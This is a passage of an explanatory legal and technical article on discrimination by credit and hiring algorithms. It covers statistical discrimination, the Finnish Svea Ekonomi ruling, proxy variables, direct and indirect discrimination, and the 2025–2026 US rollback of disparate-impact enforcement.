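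Some critics reject this use of causal models because nobody can change a person's race and observe the result, so nobody can check the model directly. Others object that race and sex are not isolated attributes that an analyst could change while keeping the rest of a person's life the same. Defenders reply that an analyst who builds a causal model must at least state which effects of the characteristic they are including. In the lending example, two analysts could agree on all eight counts but disagree about whether the members of group B, who have lower scores, would have scored differently if they had belonged to group A.

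### Why accuracy is no excuse

Economists divide discrimination by its cause. Taste-based discrimination, which Gary Becker described in 1957, comes from a dislike of dealing with some group. Statistical discrimination, which Edmund Phelps and Kenneth Arrow described in the early 1970s, occurs when a decision-maker without such a dislike uses group averages to guess facts about individuals.

Sargeant and Magnusson place the two in different parts of a single decision rule. Someone choosing rationally under uncertainty picks the action a that maximises

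Σ u(y, a) × p(y | x)

where y is the future outcome, p(y | x) is its estimated probability given what the decision-maker knows, and u is the value of that outcome to the decision-maker. A taste for discrimination changes u from group to group. Statistical discrimination leaves u alone and changes p.

In the lending example, suppose that each repaid loan earns the lender $100 and each default costs it $300. Lending is then profitable when the chance of repayment is above 75%. A prejudiced lender might treat every loan to group B as costing it a further $80 in displeasure. It would require a 95% chance of repayment from members of B and refuse even the 400 high scorers, giving up $24,000 in profit. An unprejudiced lender that knew each group's repayment rate but had no scores would approve everyone in A, where 80% repay, and refuse everyone in B, where 60% repay. That policy would earn $20,000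 and refuse 600 people who would have repaid.

A prejudiced lender may lose out to competitors, but one that uses group averages can gain an advantage, at least until a rival finds better information. With the score, for example, lending to the high scorers in both groups earns $72,000. Discrimination law prohibits what both lenders do. The leading American case on accurate averages is *City of Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978). The department paid men and women equal monthly pensions. Because women live longer on average and so collect more payments, it required them to contribute 14.84% more than men, which reduced their take-home pay. Nobody disputed the averages, but the Supreme Court held that the charge broke Title VII, because the statute protects individuals and many women do not outlive the average man. The Court reasoned that even a true generalisation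 about a group does not justify disadvantaging a member whom it does not fit.

The department also argued that it was distinguishing by longevity, not sex. The Court answered that the department had used sex alone to predict longevity, though many other factors affect how long people live. A company that enters sex into a model and calls the output "risk" faces the same objection.

*Manhart* concerned employment, and many US states still let car insurers use sex in setting premiums. The EU went further in *Test-Achats* (2011). A directive had required equal treatment of men and women in services but let member states exempt insurance if accurate actuarial data showed that sex was a determining factor in the risk. After a Belgian consumer association challenged the exemption, the Court of Justice struck it down with effect from December 21, 2012, because an exemption with no end date defeated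 the directive's aim of premiums that did not depend on sex. Women, who on average claim less on car insurance, lost a discount as a result.

These rulings limit the use of conditional estimation parity, the measure Sargeant and Magnusson propose. It requires that people with the same legitimate features have the same average estimation error in every group, where estimation error is the gap between an applicant's estimated and true probability of the outcome. The measure could detect when a lender's outdated data exaggerate the risk of lending to one group. But the pension charge in *Manhart* could satisfy it, because a charge that is accurate on average for each sex has an average error of zero for both. True probabilities also can't be observed, so an auditor could only approximate the measure.

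Age is the main exception to the ban on accurate generalisations in credit. In the US, a creditor may use age as a predictor only in a scoring system built from reasonably recent data on creditworthy and uncreditworthy applicants. The creditor must have validated the system by accepted statistical methods and must revalidate it periodically. The system may not mark down applicants aged 62 or over because of their age. UK law also lets financial firms use age to price risk. Both exceptions depend on specific legislation, and neither covers race.

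### The Finnish credit decision

In July 2015 a man in his thirties tried to buy building materials online on credit from the finance company Svea Ekonomi, which refused him. He spoke Finnish and lived in a sparsely populated part of Finland. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Finnish Credit Score Ruling raises Questions about Discrimination*, the company first told him that it did not have to justify its decision, and then that it had based the decision on a statistical credit rating. He took the matter to the Non-Discrimination Ombudsman, who investigated for more than a year, failed to broker a settlement and brought the case to the National Non-Discrimination and Equality Tribunal.

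Svea had checked its own records and a national register of payment defaults, and neither contained anything negative about him. The decision therefore rested on a score calculated from his age, sex, mother tongue and place of residence. For each category of people, the system calculated what percentage had a bad credit history and awarded points accordingly. Men got fewer points than women because they defaulted more often, and Finnish speakers got fewer than Swedish speakers. Svea never asked about his income. He would have got the credit if he had been a woman or a Swedish speaker and his other details had been the same.

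The company defended its method on economic grounds, arguing that detailed checks on each customer would have been difficult because the loans were tied to single online purchases. The tribunal accepted that lending for profit is legitimate and that the law requires lenders to assess creditworthiness. But according to Sargeant and Magnusson, it considered that such an assessment concerns the applicant's own credit behaviour, income and assets, and that a lender may not base it solely on other people's behaviour.

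The tribunal then considered the four variables separately. It held that using sex was never permissible. Language divided applicants along ethnic lines, and FIN-FSA (2020), Finland's financial supervisor, reports that the tribunal considered using language particularly reprehensible. The company had produced no evidence that living in a particular area indicates an individual's ability to repay. Using age might be acceptable, mainly for young applicants with little credit history.

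The tribunal ruled on March 21, 2018, according to the European Data Protection Board's notice *The Data Protection Ombudsman ordered Svea Ekonomi to correct its practices*. Equinet, the European network of equality bodies, describes the finding as direct multiple discrimination in its summary *Algorithms in credit scoring*. The tribunal prohibited the method and set a fine of €100,000, payable only if the company disobeyed. The Finnish broadcaster MTV Uutiset reported that Svea had six months to comply. Svea objected that no outside body should define its credit criteria. It announced an appeal but never filed one, so the decision is final. The Data Protection Ombudsman later ordered the company to tell the applicant how its automated system worked.

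The tribunal's objection to judging people by the behaviour of others would, taken literally, rule out every credit model. A lender only knows that income matters because other borrowers with low incomes have defaulted. FIN-FSA reads the law more narrowly. It says banks may use statistical methods to supplement verified information about a customer's finances, so long as the results don't discriminate, and that a bank remains responsible even if it buys the score from an outside agency.

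The case also depended on Finnish law. Finland's Non-Discrimination Act prohibits discrimination in services based on language, age and "other personal characteristics". In services, the EU directives cover only sex and racial or ethnic origin, so a tribunal applying only those directives could have acted on the man's sex and perhaps his language, but not his age. An audit that looked only for harm to women or linguistic minorities would have missed his case, because he was a man who spoke the majority language.

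### How a deleted characteristic returns

Svea's system used the protected characteristics as inputs, so an engineer could have found them by reading the input list. Deleting them might not have solved the problem, because a model can recover much of the same information from other data.

Suppose a company trains a hiring model on its managers' past ratings of staff, and the managers gave every man 10 extra points. Playing football has no bearing on the ratings, but 90% of the staff who listed football on their CVs were men, compared with 40% of the others. A linear model that includes both sex and football will give 10 points for being a man and none for football. If the company deletes sex, the weight on football becomes

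β + γδ = 0 + 10 × 0.5 = 5

where β is football's own effect, γ is the managers' bonus for men, and δ is the 50-point difference in the share of men. Football now earns applicants 5 points although it has nothing to do with the work, because it carries part of the managers' preference. The company could avoid this by keeping sex in the model during training and then giving every applicant the same value for it, but it would need data on sex to do so.

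With many variables, the reconstruction can become nearly complete. If a workforce is half men and half women, a clue that is twice as common among men as among women raises the odds that the person is a man from 1:1 to 2:1. Five such clues, if they are independent within each sex, raise the odds to 32:1, a probability of 97%. Few people will show all five, but a CV contains far more than five pieces of information.

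Amazon's engineers met this problem with the CV screener described earlier, which the company abandoned. The team began work in 2014, according to *Why Amazon’s Automated Hiring Tool Discriminated Against Women* (Goodman, 2018). Reuters, which revealed the project in 2018, reported that the models had learned from ten years of applications. They marked down the names of two women's colleges and the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain". Engineers made the programs ignore those terms, but could not be sure that the models would not find other ways to sort candidates. The models also favoured verbs such as "executed" and "captured", which were more common on male engineers' CVs. Removing a college's name is simple, but removing every verb that men use more often would leave little of the CV to assess.

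### When a stand-in counts as the characteristic

Courts do not treat every variable that carries some information about sex or race as if it were sex or race. British courts require an exact correspondence, meaning that everyone the criterion disadvantages must have the protected characteristic, but the criterion doesn't have to disadvantage everyone who has it. In *James*, men over 65 swam free, but everyone who paid because of the unequal pension age was a man.

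The Court of Justice looks for an "inextricable link" between the stand-in and the protected characteristic. In *Dekker* (1990) it held that refusing to hire a woman because she was pregnant was direct sex discrimination, since only women can be pregnant. The US Supreme Court had taken the opposite view of pregnancy in 1976, and Congress overruled it by statute two years later. In *Maruko* (2008) and *Hay* (2013), where same-sex couples could not marry, the Court of Justice treated marriage as a stand-in for heterosexuality, even though the employment benefits in *Hay* were also unavailable to unmarried opposite-sex couples.

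By contrast, the Court found no direct discrimination in *Jyske Finans* (2017), where a Danish lender had demanded extra proof of identity from a customer because he was born in Bosnia. The Court saw no inextricable link between country of birth and ethnic origin, because a country can contain several ethnic groups. Birthplace is therefore a weaker basis for a direct discrimination claim against a lender than one might expect from its statistical correlation with ethnic origin.

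A European claimant can also rely on the reasons behind a rule. In *CHEZ* (2015), a Bulgarian electricity company had put its meters six or seven metres up on poles in one district, out of customers' reach, but at about 1.7 metres elsewhere. Most people in the district were Roma, and the company said that tampering was common there. The claimant, a shopkeeper named Anelia Nikolova, was not Roma, so the district was not an exact stand-in for ethnicity. The Court of Justice held that she could still bring a claim, and that the practice would be direct discrimination if the company had adopted or kept it for reasons relating to ethnic origin. It left the Bulgarian court to decide whether the company had done so.

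*CHEZ* is relevant to any lender or insurer that uses postcodes. If managers adopt a neighbourhood rule because they associate an ethnic group with fraud, the rule may be directly discriminatory even though people of other ethnicities also live in the neighbourhood. It is less clear whether the rule is directly discriminatory if a model selects the neighbourhood and nobody has thought about ethnicity.

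American law is narrower. In *Hazen Paper Co. v. Biggins* (1993), a company fired a 62-year-old man shortly before he qualified for a pension that depended on length of service. Older workers tend to have served longer, but the Supreme Court held that firing someone over pension status is not in itself age discrimination, because years of service and age are different things. The result might have been different if the employer had used pension status to target older workers. An algorithm that finds a correlation on its own has no such purpose, so the claimant has to show that the people who built or kept it did.

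### The argument that biased algorithms discriminate directly

In *Directly Discriminatory Algorithms*, Adams-Prassl, Binns and Kelly-Lyth (2022) argue that some common forms of algorithmic bias may be direct discrimination, in which case the company cannot defend the model as accurate or proportionate. They dispute the assumption, once held by most European scholars, that claims about algorithms would be claims of indirect discrimination.

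In *Algorithmic discrimination at work*, Kelly-Lyth (2023) sets out two versions of the argument. In "inherent" discrimination, the model uses a criterion that is inseparable from the characteristic. An employer whose paper form deducted five points for attending a girls' school would be liable whatever the person adding up the points was thinking, and she sees no reason to treat software differently. In "subjective" discrimination, the characteristic influences a person's judgement, perhaps unconsciously. She and her co-authors argue that a model trained on biased recruiters' decisions can reproduce that unconscious bias, and that courts should treat the model's bias in the same way as the recruiters'.

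No court has had to decide whether Amazon's tool discriminated directly, but it partly fits both the inherent and the subjective versions. Marking down a women's college looks inherently discriminatory, because nearly all its graduates are women. The word "women's" is a slightly less exact stand-in for sex, because a man might have coached a women's team. The verbs the tool favored correspond only loosely to sex, so a claim about them would need the subjective version.

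Weerts and colleagues divide the proof of inherent direct discrimination into two parts, both of which are necessary. Proxy capacity means that one or more variables could stand in for the protected characteristic. Proxy use means that the model relies on those variables to someone's disadvantage. For example, a face photograph usually reveals skin colour, but a model that processes photographs does not necessarily treat people worse because of it.

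They illustrate capacity with a well-known dataset from the 1994 US census, which covers 48,842 people and records each person's relationship to the head of their household:

| Relationship | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Husband | 1 | 19,715 |
| Wife | 2,328 | 3 |
| Own child | 3,376 | 4,205 |
| Not in family | 5,870 | 6,713 |
| Unmarried | 3,928 | 1,197 |
| Other relative | 689 | 817 |

Over the whole column, the link between relationship and sex looks moderate, since knowing a person's relationship removes about 43% of the uncertainty about their sex. But the entries "husband" and "wife", which cover 45% of the people, predict sex almost perfectly. An auditor who relied on one overall correlation could easily miss this.

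A perfect match in the data between a variable and a protected characteristic is not enough to establish direct discrimination. All 23 people born in Laos were recorded as Asian or Pacific Islander, but 23 is a small number, and *Jyske Finans* makes it difficult to claim direct discrimination based on country of birth. Weerts and colleagues argue that courts want a deterministic link with a causal explanation, as with the category "husband", since a husband would be a wife but for his sex. Variables that are not stand-ins on their own can also become one in combination. Having attended a school that now admits both sexes reveals little about a person's sex, but if the school admitted only boys when people now over 50 were pupils, attendance and an age above 50 may together identify only men.

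An analyst can test whether a model uses a proxy by changing the proxy in an applicant's file, rerunning the model and checking whether the score falls below the cut-off. Auditors similarly swap the names on CVs. The test works for a word such as "women's" but is much harder to apply to writing style or the pixels of a photograph, because nobody can say exactly which changes would turn a woman's file into a man's.

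### Objections to the argument

It remains unsettled how closely a stand-in must match the protected characteristic. Parviainen (2024), in *Challenges of Direct Discrimination in Algorithmic Recruitment*, doubts that the Court of Justice requires a perfect match, and cites two rulings it gave on the same day in 2021. The Court held that a workplace ban on large, conspicuous signs of belief could be inextricably linked to a particular religion, even though it also covered political signs, but that a ban on all visible signs of belief was not. Parviainen suggests looking at both the share of people disadvantaged by the criterion who have the characteristic and the share of the protected group that the criterion excludes entirely. The closer either share is to 100%, the stronger the claim of direct discrimination.

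By those shares, the score in the lending example is a poor stand-in for group membership. Of the 800 people refused, 600 (75%) belong to group B, and the score excludes 60% of that group. A claimant alleging direct discrimination would have to find an input to the score that is much more closely linked to group membership.

Parviainen tests her approach on a real CV screener that, according to an audit, treated being called Jared and having played high school lacrosse as the two best signs of a good employee. She concludes that preferring Jareds could be direct sex discrimination, because it excludes virtually all women, but that preferring lacrosse players probably isn't. The first conclusion is doubtful because preferring Jareds also excludes nearly all men. Only about half of the people it disadvantages are women, and the claim would fail the British test. A woman who was turned away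 would almost certainly not have been called Jared even if she had been born a man.

A different weakness of the subjective version, which Kelly-Lyth concedes, is that it is hard to tell whether a model has copied recruiters' prejudice or detected something that predicts performance. Slow speech might correlate with high sales only because clients prefer to buy from men, and an employer may not discriminate to please its clients. Employers would need to know why a feature predicts success, which they can rarely learn from the training data.

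Scholars also disagree about what makes discrimination direct. Campbell and Smith (2022) argue in *Distinguishing Between Direct and Indirect Discrimination* that it is direct when the discriminator regards the claimant's characteristic as a reason for treating them badly. So a model that reproduces old prejudices discriminates directly only if the characteristic played a part in some person's reasoning, for instance when they chose the training data or decided to keep a model with a known bias. Adams-Prassl and his co-authors would also consider what happens inside the model. Their approach protects more people, but it could remove the justification defence that companies now have against many claims.

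Newer systems make direct discrimination harder to prove. Parviainen thinks it may be impossible to test CV screeners built on large language models, which may rely on combinations of details that no one can interpret and may give different answers to the same CV. An auditor can handle the varying answers by submitting each CV hundreds of times and comparing the averages. It is much harder to find out which combination of details lowered a score, and whether it corresponds to sex or race closely enough for a court. Sargeant and Magnusson, writing in 2025, knew of no reported UK decision on a comparable algorithm, so they tested their theory on the Finnish case.

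## Whether unequal results without intent count as discrimination

Most people rejected by a model will never prove that it used a protected characteristic or a close stand-in. The applicant from group B can still point to the gap in the lender's approval rates, which were 80% for group A and 40% for group B. In the EU and the UK, such a gap can support a claim of indirect discrimination whatever the lender intended. American lawyers have argued since the 1970s about whether an unintended gap should count and why, and the federal government changed its position in 2025. An engineer who wants to match "the legal definition" of an unfair outcome in American law therefore has to choose between competing definitions.

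### Griggs v. Duke Power

Duke Power ran a generating station in Draper, North Carolina. Before Title VII, it employed Black workers only in its labour department, where the highest-paid job paid less than the lowest-paid job in the other operating departments. On July 2, 1965, the day the statute took effect, the company began requiring applicants for jobs in the other departments to pass two aptitude tests, in addition to having the high school diploma it already required.

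Both conditions excluded far more Black applicants than white ones. In the 1960 census, 34% of white men in North Carolina had finished high school, compared with 12% of Black men. The EEOC had found in another case that 58% of white candidates and 6% of Black candidates passed a set of tests that included the two the company used. Yet white employees hired before the company required diplomas were doing their jobs well without them.

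In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the Supreme Court accepted the lower courts' finding that Duke Power had not adopted its job requirements in order to discriminate. The company had paid most of the tuition for employees who wanted to finish high school. The Court still ruled against it unanimously. Chief Justice Burger wrote that good intentions do not excuse procedures that act as "built-in headwinds" for minority groups and are unrelated to measuring ability. An employer could keep a test that Black applicants failed more often only if the test was related to job performance.

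### The three steps in Title VII

For twenty years this rule rested on court decisions alone. In *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989), a case about an Alaskan salmon cannery, the Supreme Court weakened it by requiring workers to persuade the court that a practice had no business justification. Congress reversed that part of the ruling in the Civil Rights Act of 1991 and wrote disparate impact into Title VII. A claim now has three steps:

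1. The claimant shows that a particular employment practice causes a disparate impact based on race, colour, religion, sex or national origin.
2. The employer shows that the practice is job-related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity.
3. If the employer succeeds, the claimant can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an alternative practice that would meet its needs with less disparate impact.

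None of the steps requires proof of intent. A claimant must normally identify which part of the hiring process causes the gap, but may challenge the whole process as one practice if its parts cannot be separated for analysis. That exception could help an applicant rejected by a model that uses hundreds of interacting inputs. Intent does affect the remedies. A claimant who wins without proving intent can recover lost pay and have the practice stopped, but Congress reserved compensatory and punitive damages for intentional discrimination.

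Demographic parity, which requires equal selection rates across groups, is the technical measure closest to this test. In the example, the lender's selection rates differ by 40 percentage points. That gap would help a claimant with the first step, but it does not establish its own cause and is irrelevant to the second and third steps.

### Two reasons to care about an unintended gap

Some lawyers regard an unjustified barrier as a wrong in itself. Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, defends this view in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*. She would judge any screening device by whether it measures what the job requires. She worries that AI tools will reject qualified people for reasons that nobody, including the employer, can adequately explain. Suppose Amazon had used its CV screener, and a graduate of a women's college had lost a job because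 of it. She would have lost the job whether a manager wanted to exclude women or nobody had noticed the problem, and the employer would owe her a justification either way.

Other lawyers think that discrimination means treating people differently because of race or sex, and that unequal results matter only as evidence of such treatment. An employer who wants to keep out Black workers will rarely write that down, but might choose a test that excludes them. If the test serves no plausible business purpose, a hidden motive is the most likely explanation. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), Justice Scalia suggested that disparate impact might survive as "an evidentiary tool" to "smoke out" intentional discrimination. On this view, a claim against Amazon would probably fail, because its engineers wanted the best candidates and tried to remove the bias once they found it.

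These rationales roughly match the two rival purposes of discrimination law described earlier. Legal scholars call the aim of keeping protected traits out of decisions anti-classification, and the aim of dismantling hierarchies between groups anti-subordination. Supporters of anti-classification tend to see a gap in results as evidence of discrimination at most, while supporters of anti-subordination see an unjustified gap as part of the hierarchy the law should dismantle.

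Disparate impact law doesn't exactly match the anti-subordination approach. A strict version of that approach would let only disadvantaged groups complain, and the US Commission on Civil Rights took that position in 1981, writing that disparate impact "cannot sensibly be applied to white males". But in *Griggs* the Court condemned preferences for any group, "minority or majority", and Burrows defends the rule as a protection for qualified workers of all backgrounds. People can object to pointless barriers without holding any theory about social hierarchies.

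In the lending example, the two rationales call for different evidence. A lawyer concerned with barriers would ask how well the score predicts repayment, and whether another method could have recognised more of the 240 people in group B who were refused but would have repaid. A lawyer looking for hidden intent would ask whether the lender's stated reason is genuine. Under the earlier assumption that the lender gains $100 on a repaid loan and loses $300 on a default, lending to a low scorer loses $140 on average. This expected loss explains the refusals without reference to anyone's group, so the lawyer looking for intent might not investigate further.

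### The Justice Department's opinion

In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which directed federal agencies to remove disparate impact from their guidance, regulations and enforcement. According to the order, as the Justice Department quotes it, the doctrine creates "a near insurmountable presumption" of unlawful discrimination wherever groups have different outcomes. That overstates the law, because an employer can answer the claimant's statistics at the second step.

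A more careful argument followed on June 9, 2026, in the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026). The Office is the part of the Justice Department that advises the rest of the executive branch on the law. It starts from the principle that the Constitution forbids the government to discriminate by race or to push private employers into doing so. Nearly every job requirement, it continues, affects some groups more than others. If an employer risks liability whenever it cannot meet a demanding standard of justification, its safest course is to monitor results by race and adjust its decisions until the gap closes. The government would then be causing race-based decisions. The Office concludes that the EEOC has interpreted Title VII unconstitutionally, and that disparate impact can survive only as a way to detect probable intent. It sets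 three limits:

- **Business necessity.** The employer need only show that a practice is rational, convenient or helpful for a valid business purpose. Common requirements such as aptitude tests, SAT scores and background checks are presumptively job-related.
- **Causation.** The claimant must show that the practice itself caused the gap, as opposed to outside factors or the employer's other practices, and must allege facts to that effect from the start of the case.
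- **Alternatives.** The claimant must prove that another practice would cause less disparity and work equally well, taking cost into account. If the cost or effectiveness is reasonably debatable, the employer's judgement prevails.

The Office of Legal Counsel relies heavily on *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), a Supreme Court case about section 2 of the Voting Rights Act. Congress had amended that section to forbid voting rules with discriminatory results, and for decades courts had applied it without requiring proof of intent. The majority held that a state is liable only if the circumstances strongly suggest intentional discrimination. Someone who challenges an electoral map must also produce another map that serves the state's legitimate aims just as well. Three dissenting justices thought this burden comparable to requiring evidence of a racist motive. The Office argues that Title VII should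 be interpreted the same way, because it also forbids certain results and raises the same constitutional concern.

*Callais* makes it more likely that the Supreme Court would accept this argument, but Title VII is harder to read this way than the Voting Rights Act. Congress expressly put the burden of proving job-relatedness on the employer, after *Wards Cove* had put it on the worker. Presuming that ordinary requirements are job-related shifts much of that burden back to the worker. The statute also requires courts to apply the concept of an alternative practice as the law stood on June 4, 1989, the day before the *Wards Cove* decision. The Office still cites *Wards Cove* for its requirement that an alternative be equally effective, though it can also rely on a 1988 opinion by four justices.

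*Griggs* is a further difficulty, because the Court ruled against Duke Power even though the lower courts had found no intent. The Office replies that the risk of intentional discrimination was serious, given the company's segregated jobs and when it introduced the tests. That suspicion is fair, but it was not the Court's reason for ruling against the company. The Office also lists high school graduation requirements as presumptively job-related, although Duke Power's diploma rule was one of the two conditions the Court struck down.

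The claim that disparate impact drives employers to use quotas needs evidence about how employers behave, but the Office mainly cites legal authorities. Its leading example is *Ricci*, in which the city of New Haven discarded the results of a promotion exam because white firefighters had done better than others. The case shows that the pressure exists, but also that courts can restrain an employer that overreacts, since the firefighters won.

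The opinion doesn't mention algorithms, but its approach would protect many of them. A company that trains a model to predict job performance can usually offer a correlation as its business reason. It remains unclear whether a correlation that nobody can explain, such as the CV screener's preference for people called Jared, would count as rational or arbitrary. Federal agencies customarily follow the Office's opinions, but courts are free to reject them.

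### The effects test in credit

Credit law reached a similar result by a different route. NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, an article by the consumer advocates at the National Consumer Law Center, sets out the old and new wording of the regulation. Since 1977, Regulation B had stated that Congress intended the "effects test" from *Griggs* to apply to decisions about creditworthiness. The version in force since July 21, 2026 states that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not provide for that test. A neutral criterion is now covered only if it works as a proxy that somebody designed or applied with the intention of helping or harming people because of a protected characteristic. (The same rule restricts credit programmes for disadvantaged groups.)

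This could be decisive for the invented lender. Before the change, a regulator could have asked it to justify a score that halved group B's chance of approval. Under the new wording, the regulator would have to find someone who chose the score because of its effect on the group.

The Bureau mainly argues that the effects test conflicted with the statute's wording. NCLC replies that the Act forbids discrimination "on the basis of" certain traits, which it calls the same language the Court interpreted in *Griggs*. That reply is weak, because Title VII also forbids practices that "adversely affect" a person's status as an employee, and the credit statute has no such phrase. The Act's history is better evidence for the advocates. The Senate committee's report endorsed *Griggs*, regulators of both parties applied the effects test for almost fifty years, and Congress amended the Act several times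 without removing the test.

The National Fair Housing Alliance challenged the rule in federal court in Washington before it took effect, but did not ask the judge to suspend it in the meantime. The other lawsuit, filed on October 29, suggests that no court had struck the rule down by then. Judges no longer have to defer to an agency's interpretation of an unclear statute, so they could reject the Bureau's new reading, though they would not have to defer to its old one either. Lenders may benefit from the rule even if a court strikes it down, because the Act protects creditors that follow an official rule in good faith, including one later found invalid.

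### The Uniform Guidelines

Four federal agencies adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures in 1978 to explain how they would judge hiring tests. The Guidelines contain the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb for spotting a large gap, and describe the validation studies an employer can use to show that a test is job-related. The Justice Department condemned the Guidelines in its opinion, and federal agencies began to abandon them within weeks. Effective July 31, the Office of Personnel Management removed references to the Guidelines from the government's own hiring regulations, according to NT Lakis' *OPM removes Uniform Guidelines references from federal hiring regulations*. Federal agencies must still use job-related selection methods.

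The EEOC planned to issue its own rescission of the selection standards in November 2026, effective January 2027. It voted 2–1 to rescind them on December 8, according to the website TrustList's *EEOC votes to rescind the Uniform Guidelines and the four-fifths rule*. NPR's report on that day's meeting covers the vote to end demographic reporting but does not mention this one. A vote does not change employers' obligations until the agency publishes a final rule and the rule takes effect. The commission had already voted to rescind its 2012 guidance on applicants with criminal records (Colvin, 2026, *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance*).

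Employers might lose as well as gain from these changes. *The EEOC’s Regulatory Agenda* (National Law Review, 2026) explains that both the worker's claim and the employer's defence are in the statute, so neither depends on the Guidelines. But employers would lose an officially approved method for proving the defence. Courts may keep using the old validation principles because they reflect decades of practice. A company that discards its records because an agency no longer wants them could be unable to justify its hiring model to a judge.

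### What survives in the United States

The agencies have changed what they will enforce, but Congress has not repealed disparate impact, and private claimants can still rely on it. How far they can do so depends on the type of decision and the characteristic:

| Decision | Federal basis for a claim without intent | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Employment: race, colour, religion, sex, national origin | Text of Title VII | In force, though the Justice Department reads it narrowly |
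| Employment: age 40 and over | Age Discrimination in Employment Act, under *Smith v. City of Jackson* (2005) | The June opinion does not address it; two federal appeals courts have held that job applicants cannot use it |
| Home loans: the seven Fair Housing Act characteristics | Fair Housing Act, under *Inclusive Communities* (2015) | In force; the housing department proposed in January 2026 to repeal its own regulation on the subject |
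| Car loans, credit cards and other non-housing credit | Equal Credit Opportunity Act | The new Regulation B denies that a basis exists; litigation has followed |

In *Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project*, a non-profit claimed that Texas had directed too many tax credits for low-income housing to mostly Black inner-city areas and too few to white suburbs. The Supreme Court held by five votes to four that the Fair Housing Act covers disparate impact. The majority noted that the statute refers to the consequences of actions as well as to the actor's state of mind. But it warned that a statistical gap alone does not prove a violation and that defendants should not be held liable for disparities they did not create. The non-profit eventually lost because the trial judge found that it had not proved what caused the gap.

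Both sides now cite this case, NCLC for its holding and the Justice Department for its warnings. The Department is right that the limits are part of the decision, but the Court imposed them on a form of liability that it had just confirmed does not require intent.

State law fills some of the gaps. Every state except Mississippi has a statute against credit discrimination, according to NCLC, though not all of them cover unintended effects. New York's financial regulator has reminded lenders that a disparate impact may break state law, and Maryland added protection against discriminatory effects to its housing law in May 2026. A national lender could therefore face a disparate-impact claim over credit card decisions in one state but not in another, even if it used the same model and cut-off in both.

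In September 2026, the attorneys general of Massachusetts and 13 other states replied to the federal government with their *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections*. They argued that neither the President nor federal agencies can rewrite statutes that Congress passed. They offered both rationales for disparate impact: examining a policy's effects lets enforcers remove unjustified barriers, and it can also "smoke out" disguised discrimination, the same phrase Scalia used. They acknowledge that the guidance creates no new rights, but it matters to companies because the officials who signed it can sue under their own states' laws whatever the federal government decides.

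### Settled law in the UK and the EU

Britain borrowed the idea of indirect discrimination from *Griggs* in the 1970s. It is now part of the Equality Act and the EU directives, so an agency could not remove it by revising its guidance. Amending the EU's race directive would take the agreement of every member state.

The leading British case, *Essop v Home Office* (2017), resembles a dispute over an opaque model. Home Office civil servants had to pass a Core Skills Assessment to be promoted to certain grades. Black and minority ethnic candidates passed at about 40% of the rate of white candidates, and candidates aged 35 or over did similarly badly compared with younger ones. Nobody could explain either difference. The Court of Appeal held that the claimants had to show why the test disadvantaged their group.

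The UK Supreme Court disagreed. Lady Hale wrote that the Equality Act requires a causal link between the rule and the disadvantage, but has never required an explanation of why the rule has that effect. She described the ban on indirect discrimination as a way of dealing with hidden barriers that are hard to anticipate or spot, which is close to the first American rationale. She also did not think an employer should feel accused when a court asks it to justify a rule. An employer can also defeat an individual's claim by showing that the candidate failed for an unrelated reason, such as not turning up for the test.

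*Essop* greatly reduces claimants' need to look inside a model. If the invented lender operated in Britain and the groups differed by race, a refused member of group B could rely on the approval rates of 80% and 40% without knowing which inputs produced the scores. The lender would then have to justify its cut-off. Title VII doesn't expressly require claimants to explain the disadvantage either, but the Justice Department's opinion could indirectly require them to, because they would have to rule out external causes of the gap.

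British law treats such causes very differently. In a case the Supreme Court decided together with *Essop*, Mr Naeem, a Muslim prison chaplain, challenged a pay scale that rewarded length of service. Muslim chaplains had served for less time on average because the prison service employed none on a salary until 2002, believing it had too few Muslim prisoners to need them. The Court accepted that this history was innocent but still held that the pay scale put Muslim chaplains at a disadvantage. Mr Naeem lost only because the prison service could justify the scale while it moved to a shorter one.

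## How large a gap between groups must be, and in which pool of people

A claimant who does not have to prove intent must still show that a practice harms one group more than another. Few statutes specify how much more, and the size of the gap depends on which people one counts.

### Demographic parity and the impact ratio

A decision-maker satisfies demographic parity by selecting the same share of every group. For two groups,

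P(Ŷ = 1 | G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | G = B)

where Ŷ = 1 means a favourable decision and G is the applicant's group. The invented lender approves 80% of group A and 40% of group B, so it falls well short. The impact ratio measures the shortfall by dividing a group's selection rate by that of the most favoured group. For group B it is 0.40 ÷ 0.80 = 0.5, which means that a member of B is half as likely to get a loan as a member of A.

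Neither measure depends on who would repay. A lender that could predict repayment perfectly would approve 80% of A and 60% of B and refuse only people who would default. Its impact ratio would be 0.75, so it would violate demographic parity.

Watkins, McKenna and Chen (2022) point out in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* that the ratio also changes if one counts refusals instead of approvals. If a lender approves 98% of one group and 95% of another, the impact ratio is 0.97, which looks harmless, but the lender refuses people in the second group two and a half times as often as people in the first.

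### The four-fifths rule

Under the four-fifths rule, US enforcement agencies generally regarded an impact ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. An advisory panel in California chose the figure in the early 1970s, and the Uniform Guidelines adopted it nationally in 1978. The rule gave officials a quick way to choose which employers to examine more closely, but the Guidelines did not make it conclusive. A smaller difference could count as adverse impact if it was both statistically and practically significant, and a larger one might not if it was based on small numbers.

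The rule covers only employment, so it does not apply to the hypothetical lender, whose ratio of 0.5 would have failed it by a wide margin. If the rescission that TrustList reports takes effect, the rule will lose its federal backing. Employers will still have to calculate the ratio in places such as New York City, which requires them to publish it but sets no minimum.

### When the ratio and a significance test disagree

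American courts tend to be more interested in whether chance could explain a gap. A common test divides the difference between two selection rates by the amount of random variation one would expect:

z = (p₁ − p₂) ÷ √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

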